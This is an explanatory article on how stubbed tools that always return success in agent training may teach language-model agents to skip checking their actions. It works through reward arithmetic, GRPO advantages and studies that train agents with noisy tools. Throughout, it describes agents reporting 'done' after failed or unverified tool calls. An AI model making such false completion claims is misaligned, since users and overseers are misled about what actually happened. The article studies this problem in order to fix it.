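# How always-succeeding stubbed tools can teach AI agents to assume their actions worked

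## What is an always-succeeding stub, and why do agents train against them?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool is a program or service outside the model, such as a search engine, a calendar or a hospital's record system. The agent receives an instruction and writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The tool sends back a return value, and the agent then makes another call or writes a final report for the user. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents on medical records, a small program carries out each call and adds the result to the history that the model sees. This repeats until the model gives a final response, reaches the step limit or triggers a safeguard that ends the run early. The agent learns about the world it acts on only from return values and the user's messages, so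 if a return value is wrong, the agent will be wrong about that world too, unless a later call corrects the error.

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, usually several times. A grader, which may be a program or another model, assigns each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the higher-reward ones more likely. Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026), in *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, in this way on 401 clinical tasks, with four attempts at each. Something has to respond to every tool call the model makes during these attempts.

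### A send_email function that sends nothing

The cheapest thing to put there is a stub, a few lines of code that stand in for the real service. A stub for sending email might look like this:

```python
def send_email(to, subject, body):
    return {"status": "success"}
```

An always-succeeding stub is a stand-in for a tool that returns success for any call and usually changes nothing. A stubbed email function, for example, accepts a recipient, a subject and a body, and ignores all three. It returns the same value whether the agent writes to the right address, a misspelled one or none at all. It also stores nothing, so there is no sent folder where the agent could check for the message.

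Published environments contain similar functions. The best documented is in MedAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents carry out 300 physician-written tasks on a simulated hospital record system. Agents look up records with GET requests, which reach a working record server, and place orders with POST requests, which never reach it. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, read the source code and found that the software checks only whether the order parses as JSON, a standard text format for data, and then returns the message "POST request accepted and executed successfully". No code in the repository writes the order anywhere. Invalid JSON does fail, so this is not a pure always-succeeding stub. The benchmark's designers disclosed the shortcut in their paper, but it does not appear in anything the agent reads. Researchers still use the same server.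 *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) used it in November 2026 and notes that its judges therefore assess proposed orders, not completed ones.

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, a second team (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stub with the service it replaces. They ran two small models through 1,000 attempts at MedAgentBench tasks. The agents issued 189 service requests, such as referrals, but the record server held none of them afterwards. The team then sent the same request to the real server at two addresses. The server created the order at one address and returned "400 Bad Request" at the other. In the benchmark, an agent receives the same success message whether it picks the right address or the wrong one.

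MedAgentBench is a test, but Mantravadi and colleagues built their training environment from it, and the environment inherited some of its features. They describe an environment with no server state, in which the same query always returns the same response. If an agent places an order and then searches for it, the search returns the same result as it did before the order. The study also had a separate supervised stage, which used 354 worked examples in which an acceptance message follows each order. Their grader checks the content of the request.

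### What else can stand at the other end

A stateful simulation keeps records. A stateful `send_email`, for example, would add the message to an outbox that a later call could list. *ClawsBench* (2026) supplies mock versions of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack that work this way. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) does the same in a training environment for Jira and Confluence, which are office products for tracking work and writing shared pages. An agent that creates a ticket there can fetch it again, and the environment returns to its starting state before each reward computation. A stateful simulation isn't necessarily strict, and may still accept a misspelled email address if nobody wrote a rule against it, but the agent can at least find the misspelling in the outbox.

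A language model can also simulate the tool, using the tool's description and the agent's call to generate a plausible return value. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTM*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the Generalist Tool Model, to do this for more than 20,000 tools. They trained a search agent against it, supplying the simulator with the correct answers. A training step took 105 seconds on average, compared with 661 with a real search service, and the agent's best validation score was nearly as high (0.418 compared with 0.424). With a document-retrieval tool that was not in the simulator's training data, however, the agent's accuracy rose to 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed. Switching to the real tool after 30 steps avoided the collapse and brought accuracy to 0.41.

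GTM also returns error messages, because Ren and colleagues trained it on four kinds of faulty call: wrong data types, missing parameters, extra parameters and invalid values. All four are faults in the call itself, so GTM simulating `send_email` would probably behave much like the stub when a well-formed email never arrives.

The real service is the most faithful option by definition, though even a real mail provider may accept a message immediately and return a bounce notice minutes later.

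Developers can mix these options tool by tool. *Environment simulation for evaluations*, a documentation page for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), describes a simulator that intercepts an agent's tool calls during testing. The simulator can return a fixed reply (such as a status of "ok" with an order number), inject an error with a chosen probability, use a language model to generate a reply consistent with a running record of what the agent has created, or let the call through to the real tool. The fixed reply takes one line to configure. The page covers evaluation, but developers of training environments face the same choice.

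### Why builders avoid the real service

The first reasons to train against stubs are speed and cost. Ren and colleagues cite web-search services that take two or three seconds per query and cap users at about 100 queries a minute, while some training algorithms need millions of interactions. They also cite the work of keeping up with changing interfaces. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains agents on a library of about 50,000 tool interfaces, rules out live services because of their cost, instability and privacy risks.

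A live tool can also do damage. A model makes many mistakes in training, and with a live mail account each one sends somebody a real email. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) gives the risk of unintended changes to customer data as a reason for simulating its 281 tools, and notes that companies often have no isolated copy of their systems to test on.

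Repeatability also matters in training. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), which trains agents entirely against simulated tools, points out that training runs the same task many times. If the same call in the same situation returns different results across attempts, the adjustments computed from those attempts can differ in size and even point in opposite directions. The paper addresses this by giving the simulator a memory of earlier calls and replies. A stub doesn't need this memory because it always returns the same response.

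These are reasons to avoid the real service, but a stateful simulation would satisfy most of them. Developers probably use stubs that always report success largely because they take less work to build. *ClawsBench* checked its five mock services against recordings from real accounts, fixing 11 recurring classes of bug and documenting 65 quirks of the originals in the process, whereas the `send_email` stub needs only two lines. MedAgentBench doesn't store orders because its record server would then need a reset between tasks, and the server takes around 90 seconds to start. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this reason applies only to orders the server would have accepted. A refused order leaves nothing to reset, so the environment could have passed on the refusal without that delay.

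Some builders also think the simplification loses little. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system that generates practice environments automatically, argues that the interface determines which skills an agent must exercise, so a correct call to a mock Gmail demonstrates the same capability as a correct call to the real one. This is right about composing the call, but it applies less to what the agent does afterward, when a real reply can differ from a stub's constant one. *ClawEnvKit*'s own mocks return an error on 25% of calls, so they are not always-succeeding stubs.

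### How much training assumes that tools work

Nobody appears to have published a count of always-succeeding stubs in agent training, and one would be hard to compile because the large AI developers keep most of their training environments private. The available evidence consists of general statements, one partial audit and several counterexamples.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the broadest statement in *AgentNoiseBench*, writing that both training and evaluation typically rest on "idealized assumptions", while tools in real use return failed, incomplete or misleading output. They added noise to the user instructions and tool replies in existing tests, kept each task solvable, and ran 24 models from 2025 and earlier. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. Noise in tool replies did more harm than noise in instructions, and execution failures did the most harm of the five kinds of tool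 noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models in particular suffer because developers filter such noise out of their training data, but this is a conjecture, since they didn't examine any model's training environment. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) also remarks in passing that tool calling over many turns "naturally assumes a reliable execution environment".

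Claims about benchmarks are more specific. *LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) says mocked services are "typically implemented as endpoint-level stubs or shallow API wrappers", but it also gives no count. The closest to a count is the audit by Bellibatlu and colleagues. They compared 34 state-changing tools in four benchmarks with the tools' descriptions, and extended the check to all 25 tools that write to stored data in AgentDojo, a security benchmark. At least five of the 25 behave differently from their descriptions. For example, a car-rental tool leaves the rental's end time out of the stored booking but includes it in the success message. These results don't show how common stubs are, because the audit included only tools whose code writes something, which ruled out functions like `send_email`. Bellibatlu and colleagues claim only that such defects exist in the other three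 benchmarks.

Many training environments return errors. The simulator in *ParaAgent* injects rate limits and network failures, and *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) describes tools that report invalid inputs and missing resources to teach agents to recover. The always-succeeding stub is therefore one of several practices, and we don't know how common it is. A single environment can also combine stubs with more realistic tools. MedAgentBench, for example, runs real lookups but stubs orders.

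### Two kinds of failure and three habits

A call can fail visibly or silently. In a visible failure, the return value indicates an error, as when a mail service replies that the address does not exist. In a silent failure, the return value looks normal although the call did not achieve its effect, as when the service returns "success" but the message never leaves the queue. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains agents under injected faults, makes a similar distinction. In its setting, 60% of calls are clean, 23% return an observable error such as a timeout, and 17% return a silent one such as incomplete or out-of-date data. It presents these rates as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how often real services fail. A stub can also turn a visible failure into a silent one. The misaddressed order in MedAgentBench would fail visibly on the real server, but the benchmark's fixed reply hides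 the error.

"The agent assumed it worked" can describe three habits. One is failing to read return values. For example, the mail service returns an unknown-address error, and the agent goes on to the next step as if there were no error. Careful reading fixes this, but only when the failure is visible.

An agent may also fail to run outcome checks. An outcome check is a further step to confirm that an action took effect, such as opening the sent folder and looking for the message. An agent that reads every return value carefully but never runs these checks will miss silent failures. The check takes an extra call, and it isn't possible with the `send_email` stub.

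In the remaining habit, the agent's final report tells the user that it sent the email because it made the call. This can happen without the other two habits, since an agent may receive an error, respond to it sensibly in its next step and still write "done" at the end. An agent that ran no check can also report accurately that the mail service accepted the message but that the agent hasn't confirmed delivery.

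## Why would such a stub teach an agent not to check?

Suppose an agent has called `send_email` and received "success". It can write its final report immediately or first check the sent folder for the message. Reinforcement learning makes whichever choice earns more reward more common, so training encourages checking only if it increases the agent's net reward, which it never does when the stub always succeeds.

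### When an outcome check pays

This calculation covers a single call whose return value looks normal. It assumes state-based grading, where the reward depends on the state in which the agent leaves the environment (for example, whether the message is in the outbox). It uses seven quantities, and their base-case values are illustrative, not measured.

| Symbol | Meaning | Base case |
|---|---|---|
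| p | chance that the call failed although its return value looks normal | varies |
| d | chance that the check reveals such a failure | 0.9 |
| r | chance that the agent then repairs the failure | 0.6 |
| R | reward for success | 1 |
| h | reward for honestly reporting a failure | 0 |
| f | penalty for a false completion claim | 0 |
| c | cost of the check | 0.01 |

An agent that skips the check and reports success earns R if the call worked and loses f if it didn't. Its expected reward is

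(1 − p)R − pf.

An agent that checks pays c every time. If the call failed, the check reveals this with probability d, and the agent either repairs the failure and earns R or reports it and earns h. If the check misses the failure, the agent makes the same false claim as before and loses f. Its expected reward is

(1 − p)R + p[d(rR + (1 − r)h) − (1 − d)f] − c.

Subtracting the one from the other shows that the check pays when

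p · d · (rR + (1 − r)h + f) > c.

In the base case, the left side is 0.54p, so the break-even failure rate is 0.01/0.54, or about 1.9%. If fewer than one call in 54 fails silently, an agent earns more by never checking. The break-even rate is proportional to the checking penalty c, so it is 9.3% at c = 0.05 and 0.19% at c = 0.001. The formula assumes that checks never raise false alarms and that repairs carry no penalty.

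The bracket is the value of discovering a failure. If the agent can't repair anything (r = 0), and the grader gives an honest failure report the same zero as a false claim, the bracket is zero and checking is a net loss however often calls fail. Decision theorists call this the value of information. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) take from a 1966 paper by Howard the principle that a verification has no value unless it can change what the agent does next, however much uncertainty it removes. In their example, an agent with a customer's address stored sixty days ago should use it unchecked to ship routine documents, but confirm it before shipping something valuable. The address is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, but an error does more harm when the shipment is valuable. They study checks made before an action, but the same reasoning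 applies to checks made afterward.

The same arithmetic appears in reinforcement learning theory. *Act-Then-Measure* (Krale, Simão and Jansen, 2023) describes a case in which an agent doesn't know which of two states it is in. Acting without looking earns 0.8 on average, while looking first lets the agent pick the right action every time and earns 1 − c, so it should look if c is at most 0.2. Setting p = 0.2, d = r = R = 1 and h = f = 0 in the formula above gives the same threshold.

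### What changes when no call can fail

With an always-succeeding stub, p is zero, so the left side of the inequality is zero and the agent loses c on every check. The best policy in that environment is therefore not to check. Generous rewards for honest failure reports don't change this, because there are no failures to report.

Researchers studied this problem in small simulated worlds before language-model agents became common. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) let an agent choose at each move whether to measure its new position or rely on its own estimate. One world was a chain of positions with a reward of 1 at the far end and a deduction of 0.05 for each measurement. When every move had its intended effect, the agent came to rely entirely on estimates in fewer than 30 training episodes. In a version where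 moves sometimes went the wrong way, an agent that stopped measuring too early needed more steps to reach the goal. A stub resembles the predictable chain because an agent that already knows the reply learns nothing by checking.

Krale and colleagues point out a weakness in the experiment. Bellinger's algorithm uses the same outcome to update the value of acting with a measurement and the value of acting without one, but subtracts the measurement cost only from the first. It therefore always ends up not measuring. This does no harm in the predictable chain, where the agent should stop measuring anyway, but the algorithm also stops in worlds where measuring would gain more reward than the cost takes away.

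Nam, Fleming and Brunskill (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs*, designed algorithms that can. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, where each observation of the patient cost 0.1, their best algorithm observed everything for 1,000 episodes and then planned when observation was worth paying for. It averaged a return of 0.754, compared with 0.492 for an algorithm that always observed. Constant checking is therefore a poor target too. In a stubbed environment, the same algorithm would presumably spend its first phase watching every call succeed, and then correctly plan to stop looking. (An agent that skips the observation in these models receives no information at all, whereas a language-model agent still has the return value.)

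Most training mixes tools of different kinds. Suppose 70% of an agent's calls go to stubs and 3% of the remainder fail silently. The average silent failure rate is then 0.9%, below the base-case threshold, so a habit of checking every tool would reduce reward, even though checking only the working tools would increase it. An agent that can tell the tools apart might learn to check only the ones that can fail. The stress test in *Bench2Robust* has a silent failure rate of 17%, far above the threshold.

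Call-based grading also removes the benefit of checking, because the grader rewards the agent for making the expected tool calls, whatever they achieved. If the agent discovers that its email never left the queue and sends it again, it earns nothing extra, because the original call already earned full marks. A check therefore loses c at any failure rate, even with a live mail service that drops one message in five. The exception is a task whose list of expected calls includes the check, where the agent earns the reward for checking, whatever it finds.

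*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) uses a reward with some of these features, although it trains agents in live environments. One component measures how many calls from a reference list the agent made, and another subtracts reward for calls beyond a budget. A task with four reference calls has a budget of six, so an agent could add two checks without penalty. If it checked after all four calls, it would make eight calls, and its reward would fall by a third of the penalty coefficient. The penalty is useful because rewarding only the first component encourages an agent to make as many calls as possible. Removing the penalty lowered results by about nine points across three benchmarks.

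### Where the cost comes from

Developers penalize tool calls in training because calls require a lot of computation. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain that whatever a tool returns stays in the model's context, and the model processes it again on every later turn. They examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a test of long research tasks, and judged that the agents could have dropped or merged 68% of all calls without losing the evidence for their answers. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes another method, OTC-PO, that adds a tool-use penalty to the training objective for the same reason.

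Ye and colleagues classify any call that verifies an already confirmed result as wasted. That is reasonable for research questions. But after an agent sends an email, checking the sent folder may be the only way to confirm that it was sent, and a penalty based on the number of calls applies to both kinds of check. Their reward compares the number of calls with a budget estimated for each task before training. Under the default setting, going one call over a budget of ten lowers the reward for a successful attempt by about 0.05, and going one over a budget of three lowers it by about 0.16. A repeated call counts twice. If a developer applied those penalties to outcome checks and kept the other base-case values, the break-even failure rate would rise from 1.9% to about 9% and 30%, respectively.

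This kind of pressure can also remove calls that the agent needs. Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a conventional efficiency reward for comparison, and partway through training it drifted toward making no calls. Their own reward, which also penalizes the agent for evidence it never gathers, prevented this. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) likewise warns that strong penalties early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools rather than learn when they help. The calls in those tasks gather information. When the task is to send an email, the agent can't drop the sending call without failing, so the obvious call to cut is the one that checks whether the email was sent.

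Reading a return value takes much less work than making a second call, because the text is already in the model's context. Suppose reading lowers reward by 0.0001 and an error message always reveals the failure. With the other base-case values, reading raises expected reward once one call in 6,000 fails visibly. A pure stub doesn't reach that rate, so the agent gains nothing by reading, but it also loses very little. We should therefore expect stub training to weaken the habit of checking outcomes faster than the habit of reading return values. Other tools may also help maintain the reading habit. In MedAgentBench, an agent has to read its lookup results to do the task and can safely ignore only the replies to its orders.

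### How a gap of 0.01 changes the model

A common training algorithm can magnify even a penalty of one hundredth of the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. To calculate an attempt's advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. A positive advantage makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

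Take eight attempts at an email task against a stub. All eight send the email correctly, and three also check the sent folder at a cost of 0.01. (Assume that the stub keeps enough of a record for the check to find the message.)

| | Skips the check | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 5 | 3 |
| Reward | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Reward minus group average (0.99625) | +0.00375 | −0.00625 |
| Advantage, after division by 0.00484 | +0.77 | −1.29 |

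The division has turned a 1% difference in reward into a strong push against checking. The size of the difference cancels out, so a check that lowered the reward by 0.001 would produce the same two advantages, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that software often adds to avoid dividing by zero. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that, for rewards in general, the division magnifies very small differences into values of order one. If those differences are random noise, the model learns from the noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the resulting error grows as the rewards in a group become more alike.

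The effect depends on every attempt in the group succeeding. Suppose one of the eight attempts had failed and earned 0, while four of the others skipped the check and three checked. The standard deviation would rise to 0.33, and the advantages would be +0.39 for skipping, +0.36 for checking and −2.65 for the failure. The algorithm would then reinforce checking almost as strongly as skipping. So the strong push against checking comes mainly from tasks that the agent already does reliably, and tools that never fail make such tasks more common. For pass-or-fail rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that GRPO weights an improvement at success rate q by 1/√(q(1 − q)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 99%.

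Some variants omit the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes one called Dr. GRPO, arguing that the division gives extra weight to questions that are too easy or too hard. Without the division, the advantages in the email example would stay at +0.00375 and −0.00625, about 200 times smaller, and would shrink further if checking lowered the reward by less. The agent would still learn to skip the check, but slowly, and other lessons could easily outweigh this one. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) also argues for omitting the division, because it finds that the division pushes models toward overconfident predictions of chance outcomes. A report of "done" is also a prediction about an uncertain outcome, so the same bias could plausibly affect it.

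Omitting the division also has risks. *GDPO* (2026) tested this in tool-calling training, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct format. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time, while the version trained without the division never did, and its accuracy was slightly lower (29.3% compared with 30.2%).

If checking doesn't lower the reward, all eight attempts earn 1.00. Every advantage is then zero, as *RePO* (2025) notes for any group with identical rewards, and the model learns nothing from the task. It may keep an existing habit of checking, but it won't acquire a new one. Checking is rarely free of any disadvantage, however. Even without an explicit penalty, standard GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* shows that this favors shorter answers among the correct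 ones. In a group with some failures, a successful attempt of 400 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) is reinforced 25% more per token than a successful attempt of 500 tokens that includes a check.

### Stubs without memory and transcripts without failures

A check in a stubbed environment wastes a little effort, and if the stub has no memory, the check can also do harm. In the clinical environment of Mantravadi and colleagues, for example, a search never finds the order the agent just placed. A careful agent would reasonably conclude that the order had failed and place it again. A grader designed to accept only one order may then mark the duplicate as an error or penalize the extra call.

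The break-even formula leaves out this false alarm. Let a be the chance that a check makes the agent act on a failure that didn't happen, and g the reward it loses by doing so. With a stub, the expected loss from checking is then c + ag instead of c. If c is 0.01, half of all checks lead to a duplicate order, and each duplicate loses half the reward, the expected loss is 0.26, which is 26 times c. The agent can avoid the extra loss by no longer searching for its orders, or by searching and disregarding an empty result. Both habits are dangerous with a real record system, where a missing order usually means that the order failed.

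Developers also train agents by imitation. In one common method, rejection sampling, a model attempts many tasks and the developer fine-tunes it on the attempts that a grader accepted. If the attempts ran against an always-succeeding stub, no transcript shows an agent receiving an error, trying something else or telling the user that the task failed. Using real tools, which can fail, only partly solves this. The grader accepts runs in which the agent recovered from an error, but it counts runs that ended in an honest report of failure as failures and rejects them, so the model still sees no examples of such reports.

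Public datasets for teaching tool use have a related gap. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) reports that the popular APIGen and Hermes datasets don't cover cases where the right tool is missing or the user has left out necessary information. On questions of this kind, most of the openly available 2024 models it tested tended not to respond that they couldn't answer. When offered no tools, Qwen 2.5 72B still called one 23% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 26% of the time.

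Ross and colleagues suspected the training data was the cause, and their training runs support this. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on existing tool-calling data chose a nonexistent tool 19% of the time. After further training on pairs of good and bad responses to such questions, the figure was 1.2%, and the model's score on ordinary tool calls hardly changed (62.5% compared with 62.2%). Adding the new examples to the imitation data instead worked less well, because it made the models too reluctant to call tools, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score on ordinary calls fell to 57.5%. These experiments concern what an agent does before a call, not after a failed one, but they show that a model can lack a behavior because its training data had too few examples of it, and that adding examples can supply it.

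### Why "done" is true in training and false later

An agent that reports "done" after every call to a stub is always right by the environment's standard, because the return value shows success and the grader counts the task as complete. The agent may have learned to report what the return value shows, or it may have learned to report "done" after making the call. These two rules give different reports only when a return value shows an error. The stub never returns one, so no reward computed in that environment can favor one rule over the other.

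*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem that two versions of a model can perform equally well in training but differ in new situations. Which version emerges depends on chance and on the kinds of solution that the model and training method favor. In one example, the researchers gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, where every expression had exactly two unknowns. The model was supposed to ask for the unknown values and then give the answer. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it often asked "What's 6?" first. Every sample had included a question to the user, so the samples fitted "ask for what you don't know" and "ask something before answering" equally well.

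In the best-known demonstration, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a video game agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. They expect training to settle on a substitute goal when it is simpler to learn than the intended one. Reporting a task as done after calling a tool looks like a simple substitute, because it depends only on whether the agent made the call, not on the text that came back.

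An agent may keep following a wrong rule even when it can observe evidence against it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties, even though it could observe its running reward. An agent that receives "400 Bad Request" and writes "done" would be making a similar mistake.

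When a failure is silent, both rules again give the same result, a false "done", so learning the better rule protects the agent only against visible failures.

"Goal misgeneralization" may be too strong a term for this. Shah and colleagues reserve it for models that competently pursue an unintended goal, and an agent that writes "done" out of habit may not be pursuing any goal. They also exclude cases where the designers specified the wrong objective, and grading an agent on its calls when the user cares about the result fits that description. The underlying problem, that training can't distinguish between two rules, is the same whatever we call it.

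Language models might do better than the game-playing agents because they have read a great deal of text in which people respond to error messages, whereas Langosco's agents learned from the game's pixels. "Report what the return value shows" may therefore be the more natural rule for a language model, and a stub that never contradicts it might leave it in place. A few failed calls during training might also be enough to preserve the rule. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. In a maze game, though, they varied the target's position within a region in one corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. Only training experiments can show how many failed calls a language-model agent needs to see.

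## What happens when the tools used in training are allowed to fail?

Several teams have compared agents trained with tools that sometimes fail with agents trained with tools that work. Agents that practiced with failures complete more tasks when tools fail later, and they usually do no worse when tools work. Most of these studies measured only whether the agent completed the task, not how often it checked that its actions had worked. Only OpenAI's work on GPT-5 measured whether the agent told the truth about a failure.

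### Practice with faults helps agents finish tasks

The largest model in these comparisons is LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, which has 560 billion parameters and uses about 27 billion of them for each token. Meituan trained it by reinforcement learning in more than 10,000 simulated environments with working databases, according to the company's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026). In one version of the training, Meituan added instruction noise, which made the simulated users ambiguous and variable, and tool noise, which produced failed calls, inconsistent responses and partial results. Meituan started with mild noise and increased it as the gap between the model's results with and without noise narrowed, while keeping every task solvable.

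In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same method to two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Several of the researchers work at Meituan, so the two results aren't independent. The tool faults were errors, truncated output, incorrect or inconsistent information, and unnecessary detail. They added noise to at most half of the attempts at each task, and increased it once the success rates with and without noise were less than five percentage points apart.

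Both teams tested their agents on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for shops, airlines and telecom companies, and on VitaBench, which covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. They ran each test with and without added noise. The Qwen3 rows below show averages across the two tests' six domains, and "before" means before reinforcement learning.

| Model and test | Before | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
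|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat, τ²-Bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| LongCat, τ²-Bench with noise | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |
| LongCat, VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| LongCat, VitaBench with noise | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, both tests | 19.3 | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, both tests with noise | 14.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, both tests | 28.7 | 35.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, both tests with noise | 21.5 | 27.5 | 32.1 |

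Training with noise raised scores under noise by about four to seven points and ordinary scores by one or two. The Qwen3 models were compared with models trained by the same algorithm without noise, and training with noise helped in all six domains at both sizes.

We can't tell from these numbers how much of the gain came from faulty tools, because both teams also trained with difficult users and neither reports results for training with tool noise alone. Meituan's comparison also doesn't include a failure rate. The noisy tests resemble the noisy training, too. Chen and colleagues tested their agents on *AgentNoiseBench*, which members of the same group built around similar kinds of fault, so the agents had practiced on much of what the test contained.

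GRPO and its relatives compare attempts at the same task, so an attempt can get a low score because its tools failed, even though the agent did nothing wrong. As part of their method, Chen and colleagues therefore put noisy and clean attempts in separate groups and compare attempts only within each group.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts with working tools and three succeed, and makes four with faulty tools and one succeeds. If the algorithm compares all eight together, every success gets an advantage of +1 and every failure gets −1. With separate groups, the advantages are different:

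| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Working tools | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Faulty tools | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Succeeding despite a fault now counts three times as much as an ordinary success, and a failure with faulty tools carries a third of the penalty of a failure with working ones. The agent therefore learns more from the rare attempts that overcame a fault.

Chen and colleagues also looked at what the trained agent did differently. In one retail task, a user asked to return a keyboard and a mouse while the environment produced intermittent errors and corrupted data. The original Qwen3-8B found both orders and got the user's confirmation, but then began recommending desk lamps and never processed the return. The noise-trained agent processed both returns. It succeeded on 23 noisy retail tasks that the original model failed. In 78% of them, the original model had gathered the right information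 but not taken the final action, so training mostly fixed a failure to act in these cases. The scores don't show whether training also made the agent less likely to act and then wrongly assume it had succeeded.

### Too many faults can stop an agent from learning

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with noise in every attempt and tested it on food delivery. It scored 13.3 when tested with noise and 14.8 without, up from 11.8 and 13.8 before training. Training without any noise raised the scores to 16.0 and 21.3, so constant noise removed most of the benefit of training. Limiting noise to half the attempts and gradually increasing its difficulty raised them to 21.5 and 22.3. The limit made more difference than the gradual increase, since noise of fixed difficulty under the same limit still gave 20.0 and 21.5.

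The study *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* varied the failure rate. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model on TravelPlanner, a test in which an agent searches a local database of flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary that meets the user's constraints. During training, each tool call failed at random with a fixed probability between 0% and 10%, and a failed call returned a message that the tool wasn't available. All the tools worked during testing.

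Test performance stayed roughly level up to a failure rate of 5%. At 10%, training was slower and less stable, and the final success rate fell significantly. According to the study, this happened because frequent failures kept the agent from completing itineraries, so it had too few rewarded attempts to learn from.

A failure rate of 10% per call affects far more than 10% of attempts. The worked examples that prepared this model for reinforcement learning averaged 9.2 tool calls. At that length, about 38% of attempts would include at least one failed call at a 5% failure rate, and about 62% at 10%. Longer tasks would be disrupted as often at a lower rate per call, so 5% isn't a safe limit for agents in general.

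This experiment measures the downside of training with failures but can't measure the benefit, because the researchers never tested the agents with failing tools. It also doesn't show whether the agents learned to check that their actions worked, because TravelPlanner's tools only look up information. The agents never send an email or place an order that they could then confirm.

Meituan found small gains on ordinary tests, as did Chen and colleagues, while the TravelPlanner study found no harm at low failure rates and clear harm at 10%. The training methods probably explain part of the difference. The TravelPlanner agents faced the same failure rate throughout training, and the algorithm compared attempts that happened to hit more failures with attempts that hit fewer. Chen and colleagues started without noise, kept at least half of the attempts free of it, and compared attempts made under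 similar conditions.

### Training on calls alone may weaken recovery

The comparisons so far used environments that respond to the agent's calls. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose training included no such responses. Its 199 short tasks come from five existing benchmarks, and each has a known correct tool call. To simulate failing tools, the software intercepts the model's first call and returns one of six errors: a timeout, a rate limit, an authentication error, a server error, an unreadable response or a response in the wrong format. On its next turn, the model gets full credit if it makes the correct call again and zero if it makes a wrong call or none. Across 21 models, accuracy fell by roughly 30 percentage points on average.

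Some of these models came from ToolRL, a published training recipe that uses GRPO on 4,000 fixed examples. The model writes a tool call, and the grader compares the tool's name and arguments with a reference answer. No tool runs, so the grade depends only on the call. Zhou and colleagues tested three models trained with ToolRL, along with the same models before that training.

| Model | Accuracy with working tools, before and after ToolRL | Accuracy after an error, before and after ToolRL |
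|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.3%, 70.4% | 36.8%, 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.8%, 63.8% | 37.1%, 32.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8%, 62.8% | 34.3%, 33.2% |

In all three cases, training made the model better at choosing a call and slightly worse at continuing after an error. The declines are between one and five percentage points, and Zhou and colleagues report no significance test for them. Even so, we would expect this pattern from a model that practices making calls and never has to deal with the consequences.

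Imitation had a much larger effect. A Qwen2.5-3B model fine-tuned on clean examples, which Zhou and colleagues describe as the supervised counterpart of ToolRL, scored 59.8% with working tools and about 2% after an error. This fits the concern that transcripts without failures don't teach an agent what to do when one occurs. But the model might also have lost the ability to write a valid call on any second turn, whether or not it followed an error, and the paper doesn't break down the model's mistakes.

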